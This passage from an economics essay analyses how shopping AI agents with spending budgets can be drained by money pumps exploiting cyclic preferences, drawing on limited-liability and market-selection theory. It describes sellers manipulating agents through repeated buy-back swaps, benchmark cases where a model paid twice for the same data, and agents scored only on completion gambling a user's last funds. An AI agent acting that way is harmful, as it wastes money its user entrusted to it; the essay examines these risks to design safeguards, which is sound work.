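If q is the purchase price and f is the amount lost in each round, the loss under gross counting is about B × f/q, or 2% of the budget in this example. A seller who buys the old pair back for $60 instead of $98 raises the loss to 40%, if the agent likes the new pair enough to accept. The strength of the agent's preferences therefore limits the damage here, but not when the seller can charge a fee repeatedly. Since sellers can choose the arrangement, a principal should plan for losing the full $1,000.

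Gross counting is a nuisance for honest shoppers because returned goods still use up the budget. Net counting fixes that, but it depends on refunds actually arriving. Dakota records a card refund as a new transaction with the status "returned", and tells developers that this status alone doesn't prove the money reached the customer's wallet. If a budget restored the allowance as soon as that status appeared, and a seller arranged for the refunds never to arrive, each round would add $2 to the running total while the account lost $100. The $1,000 budget would then no longer limit losses to $1,000.

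AP2 counts gross spending against the budget, without subtracting money that comes back. This is safer than counting net spending when someone tries to drain an agent through repeated buying and selling. A principal who wants returns to free up the budget can get much of the same protection by restoring it only after the refund arrives and capping the number of purchases.

### Small payments and permitted sellers

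For spending that nobody confirms, an approval threshold replaces c in the formula. With a threshold of a, the agent can lose up to n × a without a person seeing any payment, unless another limit stops it first. For example, a user who asked to confirm purchases over $50 would not see any of the 500 swaps at $2.

In the buy-and-sell version, the agent would have to ask the user to approve every $100 purchase. The user might well agree, because each request is for a pair of headphones at the normal price, and the agent does prefer them to the pair it has. To spot the exploitation, the user would need to see that the agent sold this same pair two rounds ago.

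One remedy is to apply the approval threshold to a running total. If the agent must ask before its spending since the last approval passes $50, it can make 25 swaps at $2 each but must ask before the 26th. The user can then review all of them together.

Having a person confirm every payment isn't practical when payments are tiny. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detectors for agents, reports a median payment of $0.007 among the agents whose records it used. A human review costs about a dollar, or 143 times that, so it makes sense only if the payment is large or the review can prevent a long series of further payments.

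Software could instead look for suspicious patterns, and the benchmark includes four in which each payment complies with the rules and only the sequence reveals the fraud. The detectors flagged 89% of the cases in which payments gradually increased and 53% of those in which someone split a large payment into small ones. They flagged none of the cases that rotated between payees, and only 6% of those that disguised one service as another, no better than the 6.5% rate at which they wrongly flagged honest sessions. These percentages are rough because there were only about thirty cases of each kind. The traffic was also synthetic, based on real settlements from only six agents, one of which made over 80% of the payments.

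An allowlist blocks unlisted sellers, but a listed seller can still run a money pump on the agent. If the headphone seller is on the list, the agent can lose its entire budget there. Spending caps for each seller reduce that loss. If three sellers are capped at $30 each, the headphone seller can take at most $30 of the $90 total, and the agent can lose the rest only if the other two sellers exploit it too.

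Permitted sellers can also overcharge. In six of the benchmark's twenty kinds of fraud, the seller is who it claims to be, so identity checks correctly pass. Srivastava and Paul give the example of a genuine seller who delivers a real service at 30% above its own list price. Their detectors flagged 3% of the overcharging cases. Fraudulent markups in the benchmark start at 1.15 times the quoted price, and nearly 15% of honest purchases cost more than that.

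### What tight limits cost

Lower limits reduce what an exploited agent can lose, but they also block good purchases. Suppose a user needs three $40 items in a month and would be $10 better off for each. A $90 budget blocks the third, which costs the user $10. A $120 budget would allow it but raise the most the user could lose by $30. If the chance that someone drains the agent's budget that month is π, the extra allowance gains $10 with probability 1 − π and loses $30 with probability π, so it is worth having as long as π is below one in four. Few users would think the risk is near that high, so most would reasonably choose the higher budget and accept the larger possible loss.

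A tight budget cap can block the more careful agent. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. In one task with a budget of $0.024, two of Anthropic's models had each spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing they had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another $0.001. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010. Opus spent $0.022 in total and Sonnet spent $0.013, so a budget of $0.015 would have stopped Opus's purchase but allowed Sonnet's double payment.

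Price limits have the same problem. Srivastava and Paul set their detectors to flag at most about a tenth of honest sessions, which meant allowing prices up to 1.45 times the quote. Catching noticeably more overcharging would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. A user whose agent fails at one purchase in five will probably loosen the rules or stop using the agent.

### The same flaw in a million copies

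The loss bound covers one principal. A popular model shops for a great many, and if its preferences contain a cycle, every copy has the same cycle. With N users under identical rules, the total exposure is

N × T × min(B, n × c, k × p).

A million users with budgets of $90 a month each could lose at most $90 million a month, or $1.08 billion a year. These figures are illustrative, and losses would only get that high if someone drained every budget completely. But a seller who took a single $2 fee from each user would still collect $2 million.

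Finding the cycle might take a lot of work. If it cost $50,000, no seller would do it to take $90 from one user, so the cap would be a good deterrent. But if a million users had the same model, the seller would recover the cost after 25,000 swaps at $2 each, and lowering each user's budget to $10 wouldn't change that.

Agents running on the same model do seem to make the same mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, sellers asked agents 108 times to pay again for data the agents already had, and the agents paid 52 times. Sonnet 5.5 paid again on all nine occasions and Opus 5.5 on none of nine. However, an agent can pay twice without having cyclic preferences, and each model attempted each task only once. The researchers also work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran. Still, a dishonest seller who knew which model each agent used could target the agents most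 likely to pay again.

A user who loses $2 has little reason to investigate, so users put almost no pressure on the model's developer to remove the cycle. Adding up losses across users could reveal a $2 million problem. A wallet company could do this for the agents it serves, for instance by tracking how much one seller receives from all of them.

### Measuring how costly inconsistent choices are

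The loss bound depends only on the rules, so it is the same for a nearly consistent agent and a very inconsistent one. Economists can measure the inconsistency itself with methods they developed for human shoppers.

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example that can be told with fruit. In the first week, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $4. A trader could buy that cheaper basket each week and sell the shopper the $5 one, ending the two weeks with a $2 profit and no leftover fruit.

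Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this idea into the money pump index, the amount a trader could extract as a share of what the shopper spent. If the shopper bought basket x₁ at prices p₁, x₂ at prices p₂ and so on round a cycle of inconsistent choices, the index is

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the basket after the last one is x₁ again. For the fruit, this is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

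An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is based on how much the shopper's budgets would have to shrink for the inconsistency to disappear. The $5 basket counts as preferred to the $4 one because the shopper chose it when they could have afforded either. If the shopper had only a fraction e of the money, the comparison would stop counting once 5e fell below 4. Afriat's index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains, here 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The shortfall from 1, also 20% here, measures wasted spending.

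The measures can differ widely, because Afriat's index depends on the smallest budget cut that would break a cycle of inconsistent choices, whereas the money pump index adds up the losses around the whole cycle. Suppose a shopper buys basket A for $100 when basket B costs $99, and later buys B for $100 when A costs $60. Shrinking the budgets by just over 1% removes the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 0.99. A trader could extract $1 plus $40 of the $200 spent, so the money pump index is 20.5%. The money pump index is the better guide to what a seller could take.

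Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index and Afriat's index to two years of supermarket records from 494 households in a Midwestern US city. Of these households, 396 made inconsistent choices at least once. The money pump index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. The waste measured by Afriat's index was between 2% and 2.6%.

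These households' $12.80 loss is hypothetical. The 6% is an average over the violations found, and the typical inconsistent household had only two contradictory pairs of four-week periods out of a possible 325. Some of these contradictions may not have been real, since the researchers used shelf prices and left out coupon discounts. When they allowed for errors the size of those discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent, although their test was weak by design.

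Dunbar (2024), in *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*, objects that the test assumes errors are added to prices, which means some true prices could be negative. In Dunbar's data on about 11,000 households in two US areas from 2001 to 2011, 30 to 40% of households had a positive money pump cost in an average month when compared with the month before. Dunbar prefers to interpret this cost as what households lose when they change their minds. That interpretation would be generous for a shopping agent, since its user presumably hasn't told it to change its preferences from month to month.

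Some apparent money pumps are sensible purchases. For example, a shopper might buy one each of two items at $1 apiece in November, then two of each at $2 apiece in December, because they are Christmas decorations. A trader could make $2 in total by buying the other month's bundle at current prices each month and selling the shopper the current month's bundle, losing $2 in November and gaining $4 in December. Lanier and colleagues show that a stricter measure, which requires the trader not to lose money in any round, excludes such cases. A developer checking an agent's purchase history would want the stricter measure.

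The developer also could not practically check every possible cycle, since even 26 shopping periods contain around 4 × 10²⁵ of them. Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four steps. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, proved that finding the mean or median index over all cycles belongs to a class of problems for which no fast method is known, but the highest and lowest values are quick to compute. The developer needs the highest value for an agent under attack, because a seller who understands the agent's preferences will choose the most profitable cycle.

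If an agent were as inconsistent as those Midwestern households, a 6% index would suggest a loss of about $5.40 on a $90 monthly budget. This estimate is optimistic, because supermarkets don't set their prices to exploit one household's contradictions. A seller who designs offers to exploit the agent can take far more, and the $2 swaps can take the whole budget.

There is some evidence that inconsistency matters even when nobody is exploiting it. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) found that people whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19% more household wealth. In the experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Their Afriat index averaged 0.881, which means budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. Students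 and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier version, even though it had twice as many choices and so gave them more chances to contradict themselves. The link with wealth remained after controlling for income and education, but the people who chose consistently may have been better with money in other ways.

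## Models of limited liability and who still gains from a prudent agent

A user whose agent has a $90 budget is in much the same position as a shareholder. If a company collapses, its shareholders lose what they paid for their shares but owe nothing more, however large its debts. Economists call this limited liability, and several classic models show that it can encourage people to take bad risks. If budgets had the same effect on the people who choose and train shopping agents, budgets would lead them to prefer careless agents, which is worse than failing to remove such agents.

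### How a limited loss changes the choice

Suppose someone can take a safe $5 or a gamble with equal chances of gaining $60 and losing $100. On average the gamble is worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 100, or −$20, so the safe option is better by $25. Now suppose this person can lose at most $30, and somebody else has to cover the other $70. To the person choosing, the gamble is now worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 30, or $15, which is more than the safe $5, so they should take it. But whoever covers the $70 loses $35 on average, so the gamble is still worth −$20 to the two of them together.

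If the chooser's loss is capped at L instead of $30, the gamble is worth 30 − L/2, which is more than the safe option is worth whenever L is below $50.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) used this reasoning to explain why nobody lends $100 million to a company whose owner has invested $10,000. Such an owner would choose risky projects with large possible payoffs, because the owner would keep most of the gains while the lenders bore most of the losses. In the formal version, the owner chooses between two projects with the same expected payoff, one steady and one volatile. The owner's shares work like an option to buy the company back by repaying the debt, and an option is worth more when the outcome varies more. The owner can therefore gain by promising lenders the steady project, taking their money and switching to the volatile one. The switch can benefit the owner even if the volatile project is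 worth less in total, provided the debt loses more value than the company as a whole.

However, this only works on naive lenders. Lenders who expect the switch pay less for the company's bonds, so the owner bears the cost of the switch they expect. In the example above, anyone who agreed to cover the $70 would want at least $35 in advance from a person they expected to gamble. At that price the gamble isn't worth taking, and the person would do better to find a way to commit to the safe $5.

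This is why borrowers accept covenants, which are conditions on what the company may do, and pay outside auditors to check their accounts. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could fully protect lenders, because the covenants would have to cover most of what the company does. Payment mandates have the same weakness, because a list of permitted items and sellers blocks only the bad purchases that someone thought of in advance.

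Charging more for the risk can lower a lender's returns when it can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) showed in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* that lenders may then prefer to turn some borrowers away rather than raise the interest rate. Suppose half the borrowers have a project that turns a $100 loan into $120 for certain, and the other half have one that yields $150 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which also averages $120. At 15% interest, the lender gets back $115 from each safe borrower and an average of $92 from each risky one, or $103.50 overall. At 25%, the safe borrowers leave because they would owe more than they earn, and the lender gets back an average of only $100 from each risky borrower who stays.

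The effect depends on the kind of contract. An investor who took 90% of the proceeds instead of a fixed repayment would get $108 on average from either type of borrower. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) reports that later work found the rationing in the 1981 model disappears when entrepreneurs raise money by selling shares, although models with other assumptions produce rationing of shares too.

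A payment company that refunded agents' mistakes for a flat fee could have the same problem as the lender. Users with careful agents would decide the fee wasn't worth paying and leave, and each fee increase would drive out more of them.

### Taking care when someone else may pay

Unlike lenders, accident victims usually can't charge for the risk in advance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so may take too little care or engage in dangerous activities too often.

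In Shavell's model, taking care costs x and leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

x + p(x) h.

A risk-neutral person who must pay for every accident but has assets of only y will instead minimise x + p(x) y.

Suppose p(x) is 1/(1 + x) and an accident does $100 of harm. The best level of care then costs $9 and leaves a one-in-ten chance of an accident, for a total expected cost of $19. Someone with only $36 to lose spends $5 on care, which raises the chance of an accident to one in six and the total expected cost to $21.67. The victims bear $10.67 of that total.

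A negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took less than proper care, works better here. The person with $36 can escape liability by spending $9 on care, which is less than the $11 that carelessness would cost them on average. In this example, anyone with more than $25 takes full care. Shavell proves that under this rule people always start to take full care before their assets reach the size of the possible loss.

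Insurance helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. Risk-averse people with enough assets then buy full cover and take the right amount of care. If insurers can't see how careful they are, these people buy only partial cover and generally don't take the right amount of care. People with few assets buy no insurance, because most of the premium would go towards losses they could never be made to pay. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may wrongly keep people with few assets out of some activities.

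An AI agent is the extreme case of a party that can't pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that an agent can't be legally responsible for anything under existing US law. Any legal incentive to take care therefore has to apply to the people and companies behind it.

Gollier, Koehl and Rochet show in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* that even a risk-averse company always takes more risk with limited liability than with full liability. If the company's value falls below a certain level, it will "bet for resurrection" by putting as much as it can into the risky project.

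Suppose an owner values wealth of w at √w and can stake up to $60 on a fair coin toss, with creditors covering whatever the owner can't pay. An owner with $100 won't stake the $60, because the bet is worth ½√160 + ½√40, or about 9.5, which is less than √100 = 10. An owner with $4 will, because the bet is worth ½√64 = 4, which is more than √4 = 2. Owners stake the $60 only if they have less than $20.

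Developers can put an agent in the same position by scoring it only on whether it completes the task. Suppose the agent has $20 left and has to buy headphones that normally cost $60. It loses nothing by sending the $20 to a dubious seller who offers them for that amount, since its score is zero if it buys nothing. The user would probably rather keep the $20.

### A spending cap on the same gamble

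Jensen and Meckling note that limited liability shifts the basic risk to creditors rather than removing it. A spending cap removes some of that risk by preventing payments above the cap.

If the agent has a $30 spending cap instead of limited liability, it can't take the earlier gamble when that gamble is a single $100 purchase. If it can buy a smaller share, $30 gets it equal chances of gaining $18 and losing $30. That has an expected value of −$6, so the safe $5 is still the better choice.

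In other cases the cap limits the loss without reducing the gain. Suppose the possible $60 gain comes from low prices at an unfamiliar shop, and the possible $100 loss comes from a money pump the shop might run on the agent over a month. A $30 budget stops the pump early, so using the shop is worth $15 on average, just as it was under limited liability. But here the other $70 is never lost, so nobody has to cover it. The agent is right to try the shop, because sticking to the safe option would cost the user $10 on average.

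The accident example works the same way. If a cap limits the harm itself to $36, $5 really is the best amount to spend on care, and the total expected cost falls to $11. A developer who spends less on care because of such a cap isn't shifting the cost to anyone else.

Limited liability is a concern again when an agent can run up debts outside the cap, or when the person who chooses or trains the agent doesn't bear the losses below it. For example, suppose the developer gets a tenth of whatever the agent gains but doesn't pay for any losses. The safe option earns the developer $0.50. On average, the $30 share of the gamble earns the developer $0.90 and loses the user $6. Only a cap below about $17 would make the gamble worth less to the developer than the safe option.

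### Who bears the loss below the cap

In both the United States and the European Union, who bears the loss from a payment depends first on whether the customer authorised it. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what customers can lose through unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers, and the Truth in Lending Act does the same for credit cards. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires payment companies to refund payments the customer didn't consent to, with exceptions such as fraud by the customer.

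These laws are older than shopping agents and fit them badly. When an agent wastes money within its mandate, the user has agreed to the payments, and the signed mandate is good evidence of that. A payment above the cap is much easier to call unauthorised, so the cap may also mark roughly where the user's legal protection begins, leaving the user with most of the losses below it.

Under US law, a bank transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or passcode to the person who made it. A bank could argue that this also applies to an agent with the customer's login. A credit card payment is unauthorised only if the cardholder got no benefit from it. If an agent paid $3 to swap headphones in a circle, the payment might not count as unauthorised, because the user still has the headphones.

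Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a purchase that is "authorized, delivered, and wrong". An agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every merchant has delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, the founder of Integria AI, says that no rule determines whether the user, the model provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company should bear this kind of loss. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids some of these disputes by having the user approve every purchase, a safeguard Wagman expects to disappear.

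Banks have started to use their contracts to settle who is liable for what agents do. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reported that from 24 November Wells Fargo customers would be responsible for anything outside agents did in their accounts, including mistakes. Other large US banks have also told customers that they are responsible if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked, according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026). These terms may not be fully enforceable, because customers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

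At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman suggests asking who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and cites the card industry as a precedent. It made whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave companies a strong reason to upgrade.

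Who bears an agent's losses matters for selection because it determines who has a reason to want a more careful agent. If users bear the losses, they have a reason to switch agents, but each sees only their own account. The developer then loses money only if users notice the problem and leave.

A developer who had to refund users would have a direct reason to fix the agent. But if a flaw in every copy led to a $90 million bill, a start-up with $10 million would treat it as a $10 million bill. Shavell's result suggests a partial remedy, which is to make developers liable only if they skip required tests, such as running the agent against simulated money pumps. Even a developer with fairly little money might then do the tests, because passing them would remove the liability.

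Card issuers can compare agents across many customers and refuse payments from the worst ones. But if issuers refund every mistake, users have little reason to choose an agent carefully. Issuers also resemble the insurers in Shavell's model who can't observe care, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

If the issuer takes the refund back from the merchant, a seller who runs a money pump has to return the money. This could make money pumps unprofitable even if the agents don't improve. It would also make honest merchants pay for mistakes they had no part in.

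The owner of an agent that spends cryptocurrency often cannot shift a loss to someone else afterwards. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Nobody can reverse a blockchain payment the way a bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, although some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. The owner therefore has a strong reason to want a careful agent and a low per-transaction limit.

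### Does competition favour the most profitable firms?

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which the firms that maximise profit are the ones that go bankrupt. This contradicts a familiar argument in economics that it doesn't matter whether anyone chooses carefully, because competition will bankrupt the firms that fail to maximise profit.

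In this model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and its owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve. The firm fails if the reserve runs out. Profit is the expected total of all payouts, with later ones counting for less. To maximise it, the owner lets the reserve grow to a fixed level and pays out everything above that. Because the reserve never exceeds this level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up, so the firm is certain to fail.

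An owner who pays out less may survive forever. If earnings average m a year with variance v, the owner pays out a steady w that is less than m, and the reserve starts at y, then the probability that the firm never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / v).

With m = 10, v = 100 and y = 50, a firm that pays out 9 a year has a 63% chance of surviving forever. If it pays out 6, the chance is 98%. As long as investors keep funding some firms that pay out less, almost none of the surviving firms will be profit maximisers after long enough.

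Investors will fund firms that don't maximise profit if firms differ enough in how profitable they could be, since the better ones can still offer a competitive return. The familiar argument that only profit-maximising firms get funded holds if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Such copying is unrealistic for factories, but a developer can run about as many copies of its best shopping agent as customers want. Rival developers still need time to catch up, and in the model even a short delay is enough for firms that don't maximise profit to get funding.

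A shopping agent on a monthly budget differs from these firms because it can't go bankrupt. Its user refills the budget every month, so even a disastrous month does it no lasting harm unless someone replaces it.

### When a capped difference is still worth acting on

Suppose that without a budget, agent X would lose $200 a month to bad trades and agent Y would lose $20. A $90 budget cuts the difference from $180 to $70, but Y is still clearly better. If Y would instead lose $120 without a budget, both agents lose $90 with one, and their losses no longer give anyone a reason to prefer Y.

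The budget caps how much each agent can lose in a month. If each agent's loss would otherwise be the same from month to month, the cap can shrink or erase the difference between the two agents' losses but can't reverse it.

A budget cap can reverse which of two agents costs less on average if losses are irregular. Suppose Y loses $50 every month, while X usually loses nothing but has a one-in-ten chance each month of losing $1,000. Without a cap, X costs $100 a month on average, twice as much as Y. With a $90 cap, X costs only $9 a month on average and Y still costs $50. Users with that cap are right to choose X, but they could face unexpectedly large losses if they later raise the limit. Selection under tight caps could therefore favour agents that would be dangerous without them.

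Even when the order stays the same, someone has to gain enough from the better agent to pay for it. A developer gains from fixing a flaw if

r × n × T × D > C.

Here D is how much the fix reduces each user's monthly losses under the budget, n is the number of users, and T is the number of months they use the improved agent. C is the cost of the fix, and r is the share of the savings that reaches the developer through fewer refunds or lost customers.

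Suppose the fix saves each of 100,000 users $1 a month for a year, and 5% of this reaches the developer. The developer then gains $60,000, enough to justify a $50,000 fix. If tighter budgets halve the saving to $0.50, the developer gains only $30,000 and will leave the flaw unfixed. The developer gains nothing if r is zero, for instance because card issuers refund every loss without billing the developer and users have no reason to leave.

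The difference also has to be detectable. Suppose a user's monthly spending varies for ordinary reasons with a standard deviation of $40, and one agent wastes $2 a month more than another. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each agent needs about 8 × 40² / 2², or 3,200, months of data. A single user would need 267 years with each agent. A developer with 3,200 users on each could detect the difference in a month if the users' spending is independent. Halving the difference to $1 would quadruple the data needed. Developers can also test both agents on the same simulated offers instead of waiting for real purchases, which removes most of the ordinary variation.

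Competition doesn't help if every agent has the same flaw. Jensen and Meckling make this point about badly run companies, which can survive as long as their competitors waste at least as much. If all the shopping agents on the market use the same model, unhappy users have nothing better to switch to.

Users also choose between agents based on their overall performance. If agent X wastes $2 a month more than agent Y on inconsistent trades but saves $5 more by finding better prices, users will rightly keep X.

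## Market selection theorems and traders whose losses are limited

When agents trade with their own funds, losses alone may push out bad traders. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth away from traders who decide badly until those traders no longer influence the market. Economists have proved it for some kinds of market and disproved it for others. It often fails in markets that restrict what traders can bet or borrow.

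### From firms to investors

The market selection hypothesis began as a defence of the assumption that companies maximise profit. Critics had objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to calculate how to do so. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that they don't need to, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, however they reach their decisions. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business that doesn't behave like a profit maximiser tends to lose resources, and can stay in existence "only by the addition of resources from the outside". *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes this passage in its history of the hypothesis, which Blume and Easley named. A shopping agent with a monthly budget fits Friedman's exception fairly well, because it receives new money from outside each month.

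Alchian also saw that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A market can therefore select only among the kinds of trader already in it.

In the 1960s, economists applied the argument to investors. Paul Cootner reasoned that people who forecast stock prices better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would carry more weight and move prices closer to the truth. Blume and Easley tested this kind of reasoning with a formal model in 1992 and found that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up owning everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that if nobody follows that rule, the most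 accurate forecasters don't necessarily prosper most.

This result makes it harder to argue that markets select for coherence. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A trader that knows the odds and wants the highest expected wealth will stake everything in every round, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. This trader is coherent and has correct beliefs, but it loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. A trader that maximises expected log wealth stakes only 20% of its wealth each round, and that wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. A trader with no coherent goal that happens to stake 15% each round will also outlast the first trader.

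### The theorems and their assumptions

In Sandroni's model, traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If some of them forecast accurately and all are equally patient, only the accurate forecasters survive, meaning that everyone else's consumption falls towards zero in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to any economy whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

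Both theorems apply to complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a claim on every possible event at every future date. A trader in such a market can sell claims on all its future income, including wages. The theorems also assume that traders maximise expected utility, and Blume and Easley's version assumes that the economy's total supply of goods stays between fixed limits.

Under these conditions, survival depends only on patience and on the accuracy of beliefs. If the same kind of random event repeats independently and traders never change their minds about the odds, each trader has a survival index of

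ln β − Σ π(s) ln(π(s) / b(s)).

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives next period's utility relative to this period's. The true probability of outcome s is π(s), and the trader believes it is b(s). The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and positive for any other trader. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes.

Greater patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. Believing that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time lowers a trader's index by about 0.0204. If that trader's discount factor is 0.97 and an accurate trader's is 0.95, the mistaken trader still has the higher index, and the accurate one vanishes. This is why most statements of the hypothesis add "other things equal".

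Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to Theorem 8 of the 2006 paper, a condition meant to guarantee that a trader vanishes when traders can learn and differ in patience. The index above doesn't depend on that theorem. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, prove a version of it for fixed beliefs.

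### Losing money on a fair coin

Suppose a fair coin is tossed every round, and traders can buy claims that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails. An accurate trader owns most of the money, so each claim costs 50 cents. A trader with logarithmic utility divides its wealth between the claims in proportion to its beliefs. If it has $100 and believes heads has a probability of 0.6, it spends $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and ends the round with $120 or $80.

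One heads and one tails, in either order, leave it with $96. Its wealth therefore typically shrinks at a rate of

−½ ln(1.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.04% a round,

and halves in about 34 rounds. The accurate trader spends $50 on each claim and always ends up with $100.

The mistaken trader breaks even on average, because outcomes of $120 and $80 average $100, and the same is true in every later round. But that average depends on a few extremely lucky runs, and the wealth of almost everyone who bets this way drifts towards zero.

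If a rule lets the trader stake only a tenth of its wealth, divided 60/40 as before, a trader with $100 keeps $90 in cash, spends $6 on heads and $4 on tails, and ends the round with $102 or $98. The rate of loss falls to 0.02% a round, about a hundredth of what it was, and wealth takes about 3,465 rounds to halve. The trader's wealth still shrinks toward zero, but so slowly that other factors will probably determine whether it survives.

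A limit on the stake protects a trader much less if the trader can bet more aggressively within it. The hundredfold reduction depends on the trader keeping that 60/40 split, but its original bet amounts to a net stake of $20 on heads, so under the new rule it would want to put the whole $10 on heads. It would then end the round with $110 or $90 and lose about 0.5% a round, which is only a fourfold reduction. Its wealth would halve in about 138 rounds.

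Spending limits also protect less against a money pump than against bad forecasting. Suppose an agent loses 2% of whatever it trades to swap fees. If it trades its whole fund every round, the fund halves in about 34 rounds, much like the mistaken gambler's. If it can trade only a tenth of the fund each round, halving takes about 346 rounds, ten times as long. Fees are a certain loss proportional to the amount traded, whereas bets at fair prices do damage through the swings they cause, and that damage grows with the square of the bet. Limiting trades to a tenth of the fund can therefore almost stop selection against a bad forecaster while leaving a tenth of the selection against an exploitable agent.

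How long this takes depends on how often the agent trades. The 3,465 rounds take nine and a half years at one round a day, but less than two and a half days at one a minute.

### Why a trader would bet everything

Blume and Easley's 2007 article explains why traders in a complete market might trade away all their future consumption. A trader who is sure the probability of heads is 0.6 is also sure that, in the long run, 60% of tosses will be heads. The trader therefore thinks futures in which the share settles at 50% are impossible, and is willing to sell everything it would have consumed in them. An accurate trader buys those claims, and one of those futures occurs.

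More cautious traders make smaller bets, so those with mistaken beliefs lose their share of consumption more slowly. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for a trader with logarithmic utility. If two equally patient traders both have a relative risk aversion of 2, the mistaken one's consumption still falls toward zero relative to the other's, but half as fast as with logarithmic utility, at about 1% a round in the coin example.

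*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) examines when caution can save a mistaken trader, using complete markets with two traders who differ only in their beliefs. The less accurate trader dies out if either relative risk aversion or the total supply of goods has an upper limit. But if the economy keeps growing and traders become increasingly risk averse as they get richer, the less accurate trader can keep a substantial share of consumption. It survives if risk aversion grows fast enough compared with the accumulated difference in beliefs.

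Kogan and colleagues also found that a trader can still affect prices after its share of consumption has fallen almost to zero, because its effect depends on how much that share fluctuates. Prices may therefore reflect the mistakes of an inaccurate trader even when accurate forecasters account for nearly all consumption.

### Income that a trader can't gamble away

Most people can't sell their future wages, and this is enough to keep a bad trader in the market. *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao 2014) models traders who can borrow only against an asset they own. If a bet goes wrong, they lose the asset but owe nothing more. They keep their income and can start speculating again in the same period.

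Cao proves that a trader's consumption always stays above a level c if

u(c) < [u(e) − β u(E)] / (1 − β),

where u is the utility of consumption in one period, e is the lowest income the trader ever receives, and E is the largest total supply of goods. The reasoning is that a trader can always default and live on its income, which is worth at least u(e)/(1 − β). It can't expect to consume more than the whole economy produces, so its future consumption is worth at most βu(E)/(1 − β). Today's consumption has to make up any difference. With logarithmic utility, some positive c always satisfies the condition, so every trader survives, however wrong its beliefs.

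A trader who survives in this sense may still consume very little. If a trader's income never falls below 1, total supply never exceeds 2 and the discount factor is 0.95, the formula guarantees consumption of only about two millionths of that income. The guarantee is so low because an over-optimistic trader may keep putting off consumption to buy more of the asset. Actual consumption can be far higher than this minimum.

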